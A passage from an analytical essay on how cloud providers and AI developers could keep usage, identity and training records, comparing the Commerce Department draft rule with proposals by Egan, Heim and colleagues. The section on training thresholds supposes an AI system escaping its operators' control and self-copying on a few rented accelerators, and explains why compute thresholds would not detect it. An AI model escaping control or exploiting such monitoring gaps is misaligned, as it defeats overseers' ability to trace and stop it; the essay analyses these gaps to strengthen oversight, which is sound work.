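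Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity rules, though not from the training reports, by running an approved programme to prevent abuse. When deciding whether to grant one, the Department would consider whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information. It also asked for comments on whether better log keeping should count as a security practice that could qualify a provider for an exemption. An exempt provider might therefore have less information about its customers' identities but better logs of activity on its systems, and those logs would have been more useful to the clinic.

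The draft rule rested on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the order on identity checks in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the order on training reports in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule, so only the identity checks were still supported by an order. A proposed rule doesn't bind providers until it is final.

### Records kept by AI developers

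A developer that offers a model through its own interface can see each request and the account that sent it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how such developers could respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They would prepare in advance, monitor the model's use, restrict it when necessary, and follow up afterwards. The restrictions range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down.

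In one invented scenario, journalists discover that a political opposition group has used AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer limits how many requests most customers can make, exempting approved ones such as emergency services, and then spends several months identifying the people responsible and tightening its controls. If the developer deleted its usage records after 30 days, it might be able to stop the agents but not find out who had been running them.

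The framework doesn't cover models that anyone can download. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented accelerators has no account with the developer, so an investigator would have to rely on the cloud provider and any records the customer had kept.

Other proposals would have developers keep evidence of how they trained a model. Heim and colleagues call for more research on training records that reveal any tampering and that an inspector could check without learning trade secrets. One way to do this is for the developer to keep the checkpoints that a training program saves as it runs, along with the data and settings used between them. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two would rarely match exactly because of small rounding differences between machines, so the inspector has to allow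 some tolerance.

Suppose a run lasted 90 days and saved a checkpoint every hour, giving 2,160 stretches of training to check. Repeating 30 randomly chosen stretches would take about 1.4% of the original run's computing. If the developer had falsified 10% of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be about 26%. The method is much better at exposing a largely false account of a run than at finding a small stolen dataset used for a few hours.

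At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters would take up 14 TB. Keeping one for every hour of the run would take about 30 petabytes and cost about $900,000 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. Keeping one a day would cost about $38,000 a month, but the inspector would then have to repeat a whole day of training for each check.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. According to Heim and colleagues, a method other researchers published in 2023 for verifying training data requires the developer to share sensitive data with the inspector.

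The inspector also has to know that a run took place, and the provider's billing records can help. If a customer paid for 10 million accelerator-hours but its training logs account for only 4 million, the inspector can ask about the rest. The gap alone proves little. Egan and Heim note that developers refine a model through repeated attempts, so they may use two to four times as much computing in total as the training itself requires.

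| Proposal | Who keeps the records | Which workloads | How long | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Provider | Customers above an operations threshold | No period in the list of requirements | Provider; government for high-risk customers |
| Heim and colleagues | Provider, including for its own AI work | The most advanced AI | No period in the section on record keeping | Regulators for summaries; details only for enforcement or legal proceedings |
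| Department of Commerce, identity records | Provider and its foreign resellers | All foreign customers | At least 2 years after the account is closed or last accessed | Provider's staff who need them; others as the law allows |
| Department of Commerce, training reports | The Department receives them | Foreign customers' large training runs | No period in the clause | The Department |
| Training logs and checkpoints | Developer | Training runs that are open to inspection | At least until the inspection | Inspector |

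### What a training threshold misses

Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control and runs for three days on eight rented accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations a second. It would perform 8 × 259,200 seconds × 10^15, or about 2 × 10^21 operations, which is roughly 1/50,000 of a 10^26 threshold. At that rate, it would take almost 400 years to reach the threshold and nearly 200 to trigger a warning at 50% of it.

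Egan and Heim considered this kind of customer in a footnote, which describes an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing power to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that only legitimate legal entities get access. But their checks start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, and they leave the computing used to run finished models to future work. Even if the system in this example made 100 copies of itself, each on eight accelerators, the copies would together use only about 2 × 10^23 operations in three days.

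Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Eight accelerators running for three days use 576 accelerator-hours, which a university research group could easily match over a long weekend. A threshold low enough to catch the escaped system would also catch that group, and the total number of operations wouldn't distinguish them.

A reporting threshold based on speed wouldn't help either. Biden's order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The eight accelerators together can perform 8 × 10^15, or 1/12,500 of that.

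Heim and colleagues suggest other criteria for judging the risk of a model in use, such as the scale of its deployment, its access to the internet, and how far it can act without supervision. A provider can measure some of this, but would depend on the customer to explain how much supervision the system had. If the system has escaped, there may be no customer to ask, or only the owner of a hijacked account.

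Investigators would therefore have to trace a small runaway deployment through ordinary records, such as the launch entry, the address history and the bill. Providers could improve those records without checking more customers' identities if they kept basic usage data for every accelerator and applied the threshold only to identity checks.

### What to record, and for how long

If a provider wrote one 200-byte record per accelerator per minute, a job using 10,000 accelerators for 30 days would produce 432 million records, or about 86 GB. Each record would have room for the time, the account number, the instance number, the accelerator number, and a few readings such as power use. Storing the records would cost about $2.60 a month, or $62 over two years. If the accelerators rented for $2 an hour each, the job itself would cost $14.4 million.

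A provider with a million accelerators would accumulate about 210 TB of these records in two years, and storing them would cost about $6,300 a month. Backups and a searchable index might multiply that cost several times, but it would still be a minor expense for a company of that size. The records of the runaway system's three days on eight accelerators would take up about 7 MB.

These records would show which account had used each accelerator, when the work started and stopped, and how hard the chip was working, but not the code or the data. They could help distinguish training a model from serving one, but the classifier described earlier used measurements taken every second, so researchers would have to test whether one reading a minute is enough.

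Records would be much more useful if they included the machine's public address. Someone reporting an attack from a rented accelerator machine would give an address and a time, and a single record would link these to an instance and an account, unless several customers shared a gateway. A rule limited to accelerators might not have helped the clinic, though, because guessing passwords doesn't require an accelerator, and the attacker may well have rented an ordinary machine.

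The two-year period in the Commerce draft would be long enough for most of the delays described earlier. If preserving a record takes five days, keeping it for 730 days allows a discovery delay of 725 days. That covers the average BRICKSTORM intrusion and the roughly 22 months that Microsoft's access logs would have had to last in the Storm-0558 case.

The draft's two-year period begins when the customer closes the account or last uses it, so the earliest records of an active account don't expire. If a provider instead deleted each usage record two years after writing it, records from the start of a long training run would expire before those from the end, as in the spot-machine example. Keeping all of an account's records until two years after its last use would prevent this, but the provider could then keep a ten-year customer's records for up to twelve years.

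### Who keeps the records and who can check them

The provider is the obvious custodian because it already has most of the data and the customer can't delete it. But some providers have a stake in what the records contain. Heim and colleagues point out that Google trains AI models in its own data centres, and that in 2024 Microsoft had close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon did with Anthropic. They warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

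Providers can use digital fingerprints to make it harder to alter records unnoticed. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A provider could calculate a 32-byte fingerprint of each day's usage records and send it to an independent body. If investigators asked for the records of 3 March a year later, they could recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one the independent body holds. Two years of daily fingerprints would take up about 23 KB and reveal nothing about the customers.

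A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the records since the deposit, but not that they were accurate to begin with, so a provider could hide its own training run by leaving it out. Inspectors would need to compare the records with independent evidence, such as the building's electricity use or the number of chips the company had bought. A provider that might have to erase one customer's data would also need a separate fingerprint for each customer, or the erasure would look like tampering.

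Rules also need enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. The Commerce draft would set civil penalties of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

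Under the draft, providers would have to protect identity records, for example with encryption, and share them only as the law allows. The Department could demand a copy of a provider's identification programme within ten days, but the programme describes procedures, not individual customers. Police would still need legal process to see a customer's file. None of the proposals would give a victim direct access, so the clinic would still have to go through the provider or the police.

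### Objections to the proposals

Privacy is a strong objection to the Commerce draft and a weaker one to the narrower schemes. Heim and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI involves a small number of companies, and that laws such as the GDPR mainly protect people rather than companies. That is a good answer for records of accelerator-hours, but a weaker one for company owners' home addresses and dates of birth, which Egan and Heim would have providers collect. Their threshold would at least limit the number of people affected.

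The Commerce draft has no such limit and would require providers to keep the login addresses of every foreign customer, including individuals who rent a single cheap server. The Department says it tried to make the draft consistent with the GDPR, but European customers have reason to be wary of American companies holding more data about them. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under its foreign intelligence powers, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

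Developers may also worry about trade secrets. A report giving a training run's size and expected end date would be valuable to a rival, and some cloud providers compete with their own customers. Heim and colleagues reply that usage data is essentially metadata, and that providers already collect much of it under their privacy policies. That understates how much the metadata reveals. If a classifier can distinguish training from other work using only chip readings, a competitor with the same readings could learn when a developer was training and how often its runs failed. The paper's proposal to keep the details confidential until an investigation requires them addresses the concern better. Daily totals would also reveal less than readings taken every minute.

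The cost objection is mostly about checking identities, since storing usage data is cheap. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. They reply that their scheme would affect only a small number of customers at a few large providers, which is convincing as long as the threshold stays high. The Commerce Department estimates that its draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure counts every US telecommunications reseller, nearly all of which are small businesses. The Department would let resellers adopt the identification programme of the provider whose services they sell, which would reduce the cost of designing a programme but not the cost of carrying out the checks.

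Some commenters on an earlier version of the Commerce plan said it would be ineffective because malicious customers know how to avoid identity checks. This is probably right about a small attacker with a stolen identity. It is less persuasive for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars, because the provider has time to look into where the money comes from. The draft would also help with small attackers, because although a false name is of little use to an investigator, two years of payment details and login addresses might link several false names to the same person.

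Customers might also move to providers in countries without such rules. Egan and Heim answer that US companies own most of the world's large data centres, and that the United States could persuade allies to adopt similar rules, as governments did against money laundering. As a last resort, it could withhold advanced chips from countries that refused. This might work for training runs that need tens of thousands of accelerators, which few providers can supply, but it would work poorly for small deployments, because many companies in many countries can supply eight accelerators. The Commerce draft also leaves a gap because it doesn't count a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

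If a customer leaves a US provider in June, the provider would still have to keep the customer's identity records for two years, and an investigator could use them to trace work done in March. But the move makes later workloads harder to trace.

The last objection is that a developer could divide a training run among several providers, each of which would see only its own part. Heim and colleagues reply that a leading model usually needs about ten times as much computing as the one before it. If the threshold is just above the current models, hiding the next one would take more than ten providers, and few companies have enough suitable chips. This reply is good for a run ten times above the threshold but much weaker for one only slightly above it. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations divided equally among four providers would show each of them 7.5 × 10^25, or 75% of a 10^26 threshold. A warning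 set at 50% of the threshold would alert all four, while one set at 80% would alert none.

To add up the parts, the providers would have to compare their records. Both papers suggest ways to do this without revealing the rest of their customer lists, and Egan and Heim want the government to clarify that sharing this information wouldn't break US competition law. For past workloads, investigators with legal authority could compare the records themselves. The parts of a divided run have to exchange data, and providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, so matching transfers at two providers could connect the accounts. But every provider would have to keep its records long enough. If three of the four kept theirs for two years and the fourth for 90 days, an investigator who started after six months would find records of only 2.25 × 10^26 of the 3 × 10^26 operations.
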